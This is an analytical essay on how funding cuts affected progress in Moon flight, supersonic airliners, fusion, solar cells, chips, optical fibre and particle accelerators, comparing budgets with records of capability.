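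The delay between a funding cut and its effects depends on the kind of work. Early-stage investment fell within weeks of a shock, while multiyear grants protected university researchers until they needed new ones. *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D* (Gerard, 2026) summarises estimates in which technology development brings economic benefits almost immediately and basic research has its greatest effect after about 20 years. A funder who cuts basic research might therefore see little change in products for a decade or more, but the effects of cutting development would appear much sooner.

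### Average output and the frontier

Most of these studies measure how far a group more exposed to cuts fell behind a less exposed one, not whether the best performance in the world kept rising.

A funding cut can greatly reduce total research output without delaying a new record, or stop the record while barely reducing total output. Suppose ten laboratories are equally productive, but only one is close to a new record. If the other nine lose half their funding and half their output, total output falls by 45%, but the record may still arrive on schedule. If only the leading laboratory loses half its funding and output, total output falls by 5%, but the record may never arrive. A study of average papers per laboratory would rank the first cut as more damaging, although the second is the greater threat to the record.

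Data on whole economies avoid this problem of choosing whom to compare, but they make causes much harder to establish. *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*, a Cobb County Courier article by researchers, reports that US productivity growth fell from about 2% a year to about 1% in the early 1970s. Government research spending had peaked in the mid-1960s at over 1.8% of GDP and then declined. The timing is consistent with the cuts slowing productivity growth, but oil prices also quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and productivity is only an indirect measure of any single technology's performance.

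A field can still produce major results while it is losing money and people, as American physics did in the 1970s. By 1973 the theorist Sidney Drell thought that "the field is in deep trouble", and young physicists were leaving in large numbers. In November 1974, physicists at the Stanford accelerator laboratory, where Drell worked, and at Brookhaven in New York announced one of the most important discoveries in the history of particle physics, a particle containing a new kind of quark, the charm quark. The government had built both laboratories before the cuts began.

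## Technologies that stalled: Moon flight, supersonic airliners and fusion

The last Moon landings used rockets that the US government had ordered before it cut the budget. NASA stopped ordering Moon rockets almost a year before the first landing, in July 1969. After the last landing, in December 1972, nobody travelled to the Moon for 53 years.

### Crewed flight to the Moon

One simple measure of capability in crewed spaceflight is the greatest distance from Earth that anyone has reached. It rose from about 330 kilometres in 1961 to 400,171 kilometres in April 1970, when Apollo 13 looped around the far side of the Moon after an onboard explosion prevented a landing.

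NASA's share of federal spending peaked at a little over 4% in 1966 and was about 1% by 1975. After inflation, the agency lost roughly two-thirds of its budget. The cut began three years before the first Moon landing, while the technology was advancing very fast, and the main pressures behind it were the Vietnam War and the cost of new social programmes. Because these causes were mostly unrelated to the technology's prospects, this cut is better evidence than most about how losing funding affects a technology, although there is no comparison group.

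In August 1968 NASA's administrator, James Webb, limited production of the Saturn V, the only rocket that could send people to the Moon, to the 15 already on order. In 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings. The last Saturn V to fly launched the Skylab space station in May 1973, and the two left over became museum exhibits.

The cuts also ended work on NERVA, a rocket engine in which a nuclear reactor heated hydrogen and drove it out of a nozzle. It gave about twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as the best chemical engines. Engineers had run it repeatedly on a test stand in Nevada, and NASA planners wanted nuclear engines for a crewed flight to Mars in the 1980s. The Nixon administration ended the programme in January 1973, before any engine had flown.

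Nobody else paid to continue the Moon flights. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, and Soviet leaders then gave up. Companies were already paying to launch communications satellites, but they had nothing to sell from the Moon.

NASA spent its smaller budget on the Space Shuttle, which could not leave low Earth orbit. Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, pointed out in a 2025 essay for Big Think that the farthest anyone had flown since Apollo was about 1,400 kilometres, on a private mission. The distance record set in 1970 still stood, but the distance people could travel had fallen by more than 99%. This drop does not show whether engineers could have rebuilt the Saturn V in those years.

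The gap ended in April 2026. Four astronauts left Florida on 1 April, passed behind the Moon on 6 April without landing, and splashed down after ten days (Cutmore, *Artemis II in pictures*, 2026). They reached 406,771 kilometres from Earth, less than 2% farther than Apollo 13 (Space Daily, *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth*, 2026). NASA plans to test docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in mid-2027 and to attempt a landing in 2028 at the earliest.

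Recovery was slow even after funding returned. Apollo 8 carried people around the Moon seven years after President Kennedy's 1961 call for a Moon landing. Artemis II made a similar trip more than 15 years after Congress ordered its rocket in 2010, on budgets that were a far smaller share of federal spending than Apollo's.

An alternative explanation is that Apollo stopped because it had succeeded. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union to a Moon landing, and after 1969 few politicians could say what further landings were for. The budget cut still ended the flights, but Apollo's success explains why nobody reversed it.

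NASA's later spending supports that reading. Apollo cost about $260 billion in 2020 dollars, and NASA has spent well over twice that since 1973. That was enough in total for another lunar programme, but in any one year NASA had too little to fund one alongside its other commitments, and a government agency can't easily save up over decades.

Scholl goes further and argues that Apollo itself held back spaceflight, because it left NASA with suppliers who had no reason to control costs. He credits the later fall in launch prices to SpaceX, a private company. But NASA paid about $400 million towards SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and the capsule that flies on it, and was one of the company's most important early customers. Scholl's argument also concerns the cost of reaching orbit. Even with cheaper rockets, somebody would still have had to pay for going to the Moon.

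### Supersonic airliners

For airliners, the capability measure is the cruising speed of the fastest one in service. Concorde raised it from just under the speed of sound to just over twice the speed of sound, about 2,180 kilometres an hour, when it entered service in January 1976.

Governments paid for nearly all the development of supersonic airliners. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to build Concorde together. The United States responded with the Boeing 2707, which was to carry up to 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. In March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion, the House of Representatives voted to end funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46. Boeing cancelled the aircraft with two prototypes unfinished.

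Supersonic airliners are an unusually informative case because other governments kept funding them after the United States stopped. European governments funded Concorde through every cost overrun, and the Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144. Concorde led to no faster or cheaper successor, which suggests that the lack of American money alone did not stall the technology. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which were both state-owned at the time. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, a fall in demand and rising maintenance costs. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since.

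So the stall had causes besides the vote in Congress, including fuel use. Flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add a lot of drag. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings gave about seven units of lift for every unit of drag, compared with about 17 for the Boeing 747. Concorde also had only about 100 seats, so it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as the 747. Scholl puts its fares at up to $20,000 in today's money and says it often flew half empty, even between New York and London.

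Noise was another cause, because a supersonic aircraft's shock waves reach the ground as a loud double bang all along its path. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make more than 1,200 of these booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left Concorde with ocean routes.

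Scholl thinks the ban did the most damage. He argues that supersonic travel should have started with business jets for a few rich passengers, which entrepreneurs were planning in the 1970s, and that the ban destroyed the market for them. He also thinks it protected American manufacturers, because Boeing no longer had a supersonic aircraft. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company is trying to sell a supersonic airliner.

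The order of events counts somewhat against his argument. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect and months before oil prices quadrupled. The FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines could see it coming, but Concorde also cost far more per seat than the new 747. Private money was still hard to find decades later. Aerion, an American company with a design for a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough to start production, despite claiming billions of dollars in orders.

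Attempts to revive supersonic travel have moved forward since then. Boom's small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban, and in October NASA first flew the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to soften the sonic boom to a thump. Boom also began selling gas turbines for AI data centres, partly to help pay for its airliner. The airliner is designed to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, so even if it succeeds it will be slower than Concorde and won't break the 1976 record.

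### Fusion and the triple product

Fusion's stall is easier to study in detail because physicists have tracked progress with the same measure for decades. A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most of the largest experiments use strong magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel called a tokamak.

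In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out how good a plasma has to be. Three quantities matter:

- n, the density, is the number of fuel nuclei in each cubic metre.
- T is the temperature, which physicists give in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees.
- τ, the confinement time, is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. It measures how well the plasma is insulated, and is not the length of the experiment.

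Suppose a plasma has to keep itself hot. Every fusion reaction needs two nuclei, so the heating rate depends on n squared. It is n²RE/4, where R describes how readily the nuclei react and E is the energy that each reaction leaves in the plasma. The plasma stores 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. If we ignore the energy lost as radiation, heating keeps up with the losses when

nτ ≥ 12T / (RE)

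At temperatures of roughly 10 to 20 keV, R rises approximately with the square of T. Multiplying both sides by T therefore removes the temperature from the right-hand side, and the condition becomes

nTτ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³

The left-hand side is the triple product. A plasma that meets the condition can sustain itself without outside heating, which physicists call ignition. Breakeven is an easier target, where the plasma releases as much fusion energy as the heating systems put in. The ratio of fusion energy to heating energy is the gain, Q, so breakeven is a Q of 1, which takes a triple product of about 10²¹. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) estimates that a practical power station with magnetic confinement would probably need a Q of at least 20.

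Their update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), lists results from the main experiments. Some of the tokamak records were:

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, European project in Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
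| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose almost 40,000-fold and doubled about every 20 months, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Growth was rapid through the 1970s and slowed in the 1980s, and no tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure. JET reached 2.2 × 10²⁰ in 2021 and 1.4 × 10²⁰ in 2023.

*Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) gives a different peak, 1.6 × 10²¹ at Japan's JT-60 in about 2000. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of confinement time, since Wurzel and Hsu convert the Japanese figures to the definition TFTR's physicists used. Either way, the record stopped rising by about 2000.

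Progress slowed long before it stopped, as the idea-production function would predict for a technology that gets harder to improve. The record doubled in under a year on average from 1969 to 1978, but took nearly three years to double between 1978 and 1991. From 1991 to 1995 it rose by only 30%.

The triple product is also a flawed measure of capability. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but extra temperature can't substitute for either. TFTR set its 1995 record with a plasma at 43 keV, hotter than the ideal range, and its Q in that experiment was only 0.16. JET had a lower triple product in 1997 but reached a Q of 0.63, still the highest for any tokamak. The plateau exaggerates how far research stopped, partly because later experiments often had other goals. JET's last campaigns tested long pulses and operating methods for its successor, and set records for total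 energy released, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023.

### The American budget and the 1976 plan

American funding for magnetic fusion followed the price of oil more closely than it followed progress in the physics. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces the budget from 1951. In 2000 dollars, it was $126 million in 1972, rose to $815 million in 1977 after the oil crisis, and was still $739 million in 1984. Then oil prices fell and the budget shrank almost every year, to $411 million in 1995. Congress cut it by a further 36% the next year, and by 1999 it was $235 million, 71% below the 1977 peak.

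Fusion's record made its funding easier to cut. Officials kept postponing the first power station, and by 1984 the Department of Energy was telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg thinks this realisation helped to turn Congress against large new machines. A Department of Energy (1985) plan also described the need for fusion as less urgent than in the mid-1970s.

The government had earlier spelled out what different budgets would buy. In *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the department's predecessor, described five levels of effort. Each level above the lowest had a date for a demonstration reactor, meaning a plant close enough to a commercial one for utilities to judge:

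| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

The three middle plans would have cost almost the same. The slowest of them was the most expensive because the government would have had to pay staff and run laboratories for more years.

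From 1980, actual spending was below the "moderately expanding" plan. That plan called for $613 million in 1990, in 1978 dollars, and Rowberg's figures imply that the programme received about $173 million. From 1978 to 2000 it received about $4.7 billion, less than a third of what any of the plans required, so by ERDA's own estimates the lack of a reactor by 2000 is unsurprising.

The plan is weaker evidence that the full budget would have delivered a demonstration reactor. The people who ran the programme wrote it, and they had reason to be optimistic. The route to that reactor was a series of four large tokamaks, and the United States built only the first, TFTR. Congress expected TFTR to reach breakeven, but its best Q was 0.28. The planners also budgeted $800 million, about $4 billion in today's money, for an experimental reactor that would generate electricity. ITER, the international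 tokamak now under construction in France, will cost well over €20 billion and will not generate any. Dividing the work among dozens of countries explains some of that cost, but probably not all of it.

### Money or the next machine

The timing of the plateau fits a shortage of new machines. TFTR, which Congress approved in the mid-1970s, started running in 1982 and set its record in 1995. Rowberg notes that the United States built no new major fusion facility after 1983. The United States shut a large experiment on a rival design, the magnetic mirror, then cancelled the Compact Ignition Torus in the early 1990s and the Tokamak Physics Experiment in 1995. Congress ordered American scientists to leave ITER in 1998, and the country rejoined in 2003.

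But American cuts alone can't explain a worldwide plateau. By 1999 Japan and the European Union were each running larger programmes than the United States, and neither beat TFTR's record with the machines it had. Physicists had reached the limit of their existing tokamaks. One way to improve confinement is to build a bigger tokamak, because heat then has further to travel before it escapes. ITER will hold roughly ten times as much plasma as JET, and Wurzel and Hsu list its projected triple product as 7.4 × 10²¹, about nine times the record.

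*Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* argues that no single country could afford this next level. Rowberg writes that it cost more than any one country was "willing to pay", which seems more accurate. The whole "aggressive" plan would have cost about $38 billion in 2000 dollars over two decades, a small fraction of what the country spent on Apollo. The smallest useful project cost more than governments wanted to spend on a distant source of energy.

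A cheaper next step may also have existed. A stronger magnetic field can partly make up for a smaller machine, and *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (2023) describes how compact tokamaks with copper magnets dominated American plans for net energy in the 1980s and 1990s. The Compact Ignition Torus came out of this work, but in 1988 Congress refused to fund its construction because of budget constraints. If it had worked, the record might have risen around 2000 without ITER. Nobody built a copper machine of that kind, so the physics remains untested, but this is the strongest argument that a lack of money stalled fusion.

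Since 2006, a lack of funding has been a poor explanation for fusion's slow progress. That year seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, signed the agreement to build ITER, and they have paid for it ever since. Delays have pushed back its first full experiments with deuterium and tritium to 2039. The idea for the machine dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, 54 years before those experiments are due. A capability measure can evidently stay flat for decades while billions are spent on raising it.

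I think funding cuts and the lack of agreement on cost explain much of fusion's plateau up to 2006, while ITER's size and slow progress explain most of what followed.

### New money and new records

Laser fusion avoided the plateau because it had another source of funding. Lasers crush a tiny fuel capsule, and the plasma burns before it can fly apart. The physics overlaps with that of nuclear weapons, so the American weapons budget has paid for most of the work. The National Ignition Facility in California raised its Q from 0.01 in 2013 to 1.5 in December 2022, when it became the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven, and to 4.13 in April 2025. These figures count only the energy in the laser beams as input. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the best shot released 8.6 megajoules.

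Private money has changed the prospects for tokamaks. Their magnets used to need either copper, which overheats, or superconductors that stop superconducting in very strong fields. A newer superconductor called REBCO tolerates much stronger fields. Physicists discovered it in 1987, but manufacturers have only recently made enough good tape at a low enough price for a large magnet. Fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. A much smaller tokamak can therefore aim for breakeven.

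Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised nearly $3 billion to do this. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard (2025), told Congress that the company was aiming for net energy from its SPARC tokamak in 2027 and that a power station would follow in the early 2030s, with Google as a customer. Wurzel and Hsu's table implies a projected peak triple product for SPARC of about 6 × 10²¹, nearly eight times the record, though the company's minimum goal is lower.

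No private company has yet advanced the frontier of magnetic fusion, though SPARC may do so once it runs. Tokamak Energy, a British company, announced that its ST40 machine had set its own record for triple product at the end of 2025, but the machine's published result from 2022 was less than a hundredth of TFTR's. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) rejects the idea that commercial fusion is likely within 10 to 20 years.

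Public funding has only partly recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* puts the federal fusion budget at $790 million in 2025, a little over half of the 1977 peak after inflation. In June 2026 the Department of Energy published a road map for commercial fusion within about a decade. At the same time, the administration was asking for a cut of roughly $40 million (Marshall 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

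### How the three cases compare

In all three cases, governments chose the goal and paid for almost everything, for reasons that did not last. Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the Moon landings and the supersonic airliners, and the oil crisis drove fusion's best-funded years. None earned enough from customers to pay for its next step. Concorde's fares, for example, never came close to covering the cost of developing a successor. Progress also required very large projects that a much smaller budget could not fund.

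Funding explains the three stalls to different degrees. It accounts almost entirely for the gap in Moon flights, since the rockets worked, the flights stopped when the US government stopped paying, and they resumed after it paid again. Supersonic airliners stalled in Europe even though their funding continued, because passengers would not pay enough to cover the cost of the fuel and the small cabin. Fusion is an intermediate case, because funders cut its budgets but never ended them, and laboratories kept learning while the record went unbroken.

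That difference affected what each field had left to build on. Fusion still had working tokamaks and trained physicists when better magnets became available, and investors could use both. NASA had to develop a new Moon rocket, and Boom is designing an airliner more than 20 years after Concorde's last flight.

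## Technologies that kept advancing: solar cells, chips, optical fibre and accelerators

Solar power lost most of its American government funding in the same decade as fusion, and partly for the same reason, the fall in oil prices. But manufacturers kept making solar panels, which kept getting cheaper. Computer chips, optical fibre and particle accelerators also kept improving after a sharp loss of money. Of the four, only chips clearly kept improving at their earlier pace.

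### Solar cells

A solar cell turns sunlight directly into electricity, and a module is a panel of connected cells. The usual measure of progress is a module's price per watt of output in full sun. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists prices of $115 per watt in 1975 and $32 in 1980, in 2021 dollars.

The US government paid for much of that progress. According to Pegram's *The Federal Photovoltaics Commercialization Program* (1989), its budget for solar cells rose from less than $1 million in 1972 to $150 million in 1980. President Reagan, who wanted less government involvement in energy, took office in 1981, and by 1984 the budget had fallen to $50 million. By 1989 it was $35.5 million, 84% below the peak after adjusting for inflation. The cuts would have been deeper if Congress had approved Reagan's requests. For 1983, for example, he asked for $27 million and Congress provided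 $58 million.

Ideology was not the only cause. Cheaper oil made alternatives less valuable, and Pegram found that early studies, mostly by advocates of solar power, had overstated its benefits. In 1973 experts thought that a ten-year programme could bring the price down to 50 cents a watt by 1985, at an estimated federal cost of about $300 million to $800 million. By 1985 the government had spent about $510 million in 1974 dollars, which was within that range, but in 1986 a watt still cost roughly $2.50 in 1974 dollars, five times the target.

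The cuts still did damage. Morton Prince, who ran the government's solar cell programme, later said "I was losing all my best people" (CleanTechnica, *John Perlin's Photovoltaics Miniseries #13*, 2015). Tax credits for buyers were also shrinking. American manufacturers' shipments of subsidised modules fell from 8.5 megawatts in 1983 to 1.5 megawatts in 1985. Photowatt, Solar Power Corporation, Martin Marietta and Solenergy left the American industry between 1983 and 1985, and the two largest producers laid off staff.

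World shipments hardly changed, because other customers replaced the subsidised ones. *Photovoltaic Industry Progress From 1980 to Mid 1986* (Watts and Smith, 1986) reports that sales to large power stations fell by 6.7 megawatts between 1983 and 1985. Sales of cells for calculators, watches and other consumer goods rose by 3.1 megawatts over the same period, and sales for places far from the electricity grid rose by 3.6 megawatts, together exactly offsetting the loss.

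These customers could pay prices that no power company would accept. A calculator needs so little electricity that the price per watt barely affects its cost. Oil companies had powered unstaffed platforms in the Gulf of Mexico with heavy lead-acid batteries that cost more than $2,100 each, and solar panels were cheaper. Telephone companies bought panels for relay stations on remote hills. New factories were also affordable. The American manufacturer Chronar opened one in New York State in December 1984 for $6 million.

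Foreign governments replaced only part of the lost research money. *Photovoltaic Industry Progress through 1984* (Watts, Smith and Dirks, 1985) compared American funding with that of Japan's Sunshine Project, a long-term energy research programme. Between 1980 and 1984 the American budget fell by $101 million, while the Japanese budget rose by about $21 million, to $30.5 million. Japan gained more in manufacturing, where its companies' shipments rose from 0.5 megawatts in 1980 to 8.1 megawatts in 1985, when they overtook American companies.

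Prices kept falling after the cuts, but the decline slowed for over 25 years. The growth rates below come from Gapminder's figures for prices and total installed capacity worldwide.

| Period | Price per watt at the end (2021 dollars) | Average fall in price per year | Average growth in total capacity per year | Fall in price per doubling of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | $31.88 | 23% | 71% | 28% |
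| 1980–1987 | $10.55 | 15% | 46% | 25% |
| 1987–2000 | $5.66 | 5% | 19% | 17% |
| 2000–2008 | $4.15 | 4% | 38% | 8% |
| 2008–2022 | $0.26 | 18% | 36% | 36% |

Wright's law accounts for most of the slowdown after 1987. If the price had kept falling by 25% each time capacity doubled, capacity growth of 19% a year would have lowered it by about 7% a year. It actually fell by 5% a year. Calculators and remote power sustained the industry, but they were small markets, so manufacturers had little reason to expand quickly.

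Price is an imperfect measure of the technology, however. Watts and Smith attributed the steep fall in the mid-1980s mainly to Japanese and European companies competing for American customers, and production costs had not fallen as much. That probably explains why prices stayed at about $10 from 1987 to 1990. Prices rose between 2004 and 2007, although the industry was growing very fast. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, estimates that about half of the increase came from more expensive materials. The rest probably came from generous subsidies, which made buyers willing to pay more.

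Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin, also gives evidence that the research cuts mattered. Almost all of the 20 most important improvements in solar cells date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Most came from the United States, which spent over $1 billion on research in that decade. Universities and government laboratories achieved 10 of the 16 advances in record cell efficiency after 1980, so manufacturers relying on calculator sales could not easily have replaced that work. But some of the improvements may have clustered in that decade because researchers in a new field tend to find the easiest ideas first.

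Governments later became the main customers again. In 1994 Japan introduced a subsidy for rooftop panels and announced that it would phase it out over ten years, which let manufacturers predict demand. Germany had supported rooftop panels since the early 1990s, and from 2000 it guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. Larger factories then accounted for much of the fall in costs. Solar cell prices eventually fell below the American programme's targets, but decades late. In an interview on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, Nemet guessed that a bigger early push could have brought cheap solar power 15 to 20 years sooner.

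### Chips

Chipmakers measure progress in manufacturing generations. Each generation shrinks the parts of a transistor, so that about twice as many transistors fit in the same area. By 2001 the leading companies were introducing a generation about every two years.

In 2001 the chip industry had its worst slump on record, because companies had bought too much computer and network equipment during the dot-com boom and stopped ordering. World chip revenue fell by 33% to $152 billion, according to estimates in Vision Systems Design's *Preliminary statistics show 2001 as worst year for semiconductor industry* (2001). Chipmakers cut their capital spending by 29%, and sales of chipmaking machines fell by 37%, according to the magazine's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002).

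Intel, the largest chipmaker, instead raised capital spending from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion, although its revenue fell by 21%. It kept its research budget almost unchanged, at $3.8 billion. Together these took 42% of its revenue, up from 31% the year before. Its next manufacturing process, with 0.13-micron features, went into production months ahead of schedule, and four factories were using it by the end of the year.

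Intel's *2001 Annual Report* explains that chip factories lose their value quickly because customers want the newest chips, or in its words, "capacity wilts like lettuce". An industry can therefore have far too many old factories and too few new ones. Each new generation of chip technology also lowers costs, which matters even more when prices are falling. Moving to 0.13 microns made Intel's main processor nearly 30% smaller, so more fit on each silicon wafer. Intel also expected larger wafers to cut the cost of each chip by 30%.

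Intel did not keep up its spending. By January 2002 it was planning to cut capital spending to $5.5 billion, eWeek's *Tough Year for Intel Ends on Upbeat Note* reported. It still kept to its schedule, starting production of its next generation of chip technology in 2003 and the one after that in 2005. A chipmaker can cut a large part of its capital budget without delaying new generations, because much of the money buys extra capacity to make chips it already knows how to make.

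Suppliers also protected their research. Semiconductor Digest reported during the slump that Applied Materials, the largest maker of chipmaking machines, had kept its research budget of about $1.2 billion intact. The company's chief executive expected customers to switch to the larger wafers, but did not know when. Equipment makers had prepared for the switch in the late 1990s, but it took longer than planned, and an earlier downturn had already delayed it. The slump therefore affected the speed of the switch more than it affected the size of the transistors.

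Chips also kept advancing through the financial crisis. In 2009 world chip revenue fell by about 9%, and sales of chipmaking machines fell by almost half. That February, Intel said it would spend $7 billion over two years on American factories for its next generation of chips. Production of that generation began in 2009, two years after the previous one, and the generation after that followed in 2011. Equipment sales more than doubled in 2010, so the cut was very short.

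Chips kept advancing through the two slumps because a few companies could still pay for the work, so the slumps don't show that money was unimportant. The leading companies were still profitable or could borrow, and spending returned within a few years. Weaker companies dropped out. More than twenty manufacturers could make chips at 0.13 microns, but only three reached the 7-nanometre generation of the late 2010s. Rising costs caused most of that decline, and the slumps probably sped it up.

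Other measures of chip performance did stall, but for technical reasons. The fastest Intel processor ran at 2 gigahertz in August 2001 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, after which speeds levelled off because faster chips ran too hot. Intel had warned in a 2001 report that smaller transistors would leak more current and use more power. The worst delay to a manufacturing generation came later, when Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late, in 2019. Intel's revenue was at record levels during those years.

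### Optical fibre

In the late 1990s telecom companies laid cable on the assumption that internet traffic was growing tenfold every year. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that it was only doubling each year. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 1,000, while annual doubling multiplies it by eight.

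The crash came in 2000. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest network builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and many surviving companies lost 90% or more of their peak value. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending by 2003. Makers of fibre and the equipment that sends light through it fared worse, because their customers already owned more cable than they could use. Less than a tenth of the fibre in the ground was carrying any traffic.

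Traffic kept growing through the crash, and users gained from the surplus because the new owners of bankrupt networks had paid so little that they could sell capacity cheaply. Much of the cost of a network goes on digging trenches and laying ducts for the fibre, and ducts last for decades. If companies are using 5% of their fibre and traffic doubles every year, they will need all of it in a little over four years, or later if better equipment lets each fibre carry more. The common claim that a crash leaves useful infrastructure behind is therefore right about fibre, at least for the people who used it.

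Progress at the frontier, however, slowed after 2001. The frontier is usually measured by the most data that researchers have sent through a single fibre in one second. That record rose from about 1 terabit (a trillion bits) in 1996 to 10.9 in 2001, set by a team at the Japanese company NEC. It was only 14 terabits in 2006 and reached 102 in 2011, so the first tenfold rise took five years and the next took ten.

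The crash coincided with a technical limit. Engineers had raised capacity mainly by sending more colours of light through the same fibre, but the amplifiers that boost the signal work over only a limited range of colours. By 2001 the record experiments had filled most of that range. Further progress required packing more data into each colour, which needed receivers with very fast chips to decode the light. These receivers became practical only later in the decade.

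It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the crash and how much from the limit, but later results suggest the limit mattered more. By 2024 researchers had sent 402 terabits a second through a standard fibre. That record had grown only about 11% a year since 2011, although the large internet companies were by then spending heavily on networks. The crash probably contributed in the years just after 2001, when equipment makers had less money for research and a network owner with dozens of unused fibres could connect another one instead of buying a machine to send more data through a fibre already in use.

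Unused capacity in leftover infrastructure keeps a service cheap for its users, but it also removes the customers who would have paid for the next improvement. Chipmakers avoided this problem because their old factories lost value so fast.

The economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer that the data centres used to train AI may have a useful life of only three to five years, and that their specialised chips suit few other jobs. If their owners stopped using them, these data centres would leave less behind than fibre did, but they would compete with new equipment for a shorter time.

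### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators smash particles together so that physicists can study what comes out. The capability measure here is the highest collision energy, in teraelectronvolts (TeV), because more energy allows physicists to make heavier particles. The record rose about thirtyfold from the early 1970s to 1986, when the Tevatron, a ring near Chicago, was colliding protons and antiprotons at 1.8 TeV.

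American physicists wanted their next accelerator to reach much higher energies. The Superconducting Super Collider was to collide protons at 40 TeV in an underground ring 87 kilometres around, south of Dallas. President Reagan approved it in 1987. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion that year to about $11 billion in 1993, and other countries contributed far less than Congress had hoped. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had bored more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

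Congress objected to the cost overruns at a time of large budget deficits, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the argument from national prestige. The physics had not failed, but the rising cost was partly due to the technology, because each increase in energy with existing designs required a larger ring or stronger magnets.

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. A treaty commits CERN's member states to pay according to the size of their economies, which protects its budget from a single year's vote in one parliament. CERN also had a 27-kilometre circular tunnel built for an earlier collider. Reusing it made the project far cheaper but limited the new collider's energy to 14 TeV. The United States, which had cancelled its own collider, later contributed $531 million.

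| Machine | Collision energy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tevatron | 1.8 TeV | 1986 |
| Super Collider (planned) | 40 TeV | About 2000 |
| Large Hadron Collider, first record | 2.36 TeV | 2009 |
| Large Hadron Collider, first physics run | 7 TeV | 2010 |
| Large Hadron Collider, highest so far | 13.6 TeV | 2022 |

The Large Hadron Collider first circulated a beam in September 2008, but nine days later an electrical fault damaged its magnets, and repairs took more than a year. Its first big increase in collision energy therefore came about ten years after the Super Collider was due to open, and reached less than a fifth of the energy planned for that machine. The highest energy it has reached since is about a third of the Super Collider's planned energy. The record collision energy rose by about 6% a year between 1986 and 2022, compared with about 25% a year in the previous fifteen years. The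 larger ring that CERN has proposed would not collide protons at higher energies until the 2070s.

The Super Collider might not have met its schedule either. Large accelerators often run late, and Europe's Large Hadron Collider opened several years after its first target date. AI Impacts describes the growth in record energy as three successive curves, with progress slowing as each design neared its limits and speeding up when a new one arrived. The last curve began around 1970. Its shape would lead us to expect some of the slowdown after 1986, although a 40 TeV collider would have kept the record rising for longer.

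Comparing the two colliders by energy alone understates the research capability physicists kept after the American one was cancelled. CERN designed its collider to produce about ten times as many collisions per second as the American one would have, partly to make up for its lower energy, since more collisions produce more rare events. In 2012 physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle that both machines were largely designed to find.

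### What the four cases share

Funding fell sharply in all four cases but never stopped. Those who kept paying did so for their own reasons, not to rescue the technology from someone else's budget cut. Calculator makers needed a small power source, Intel needed new chips to sell, and European governments had treaty obligations.

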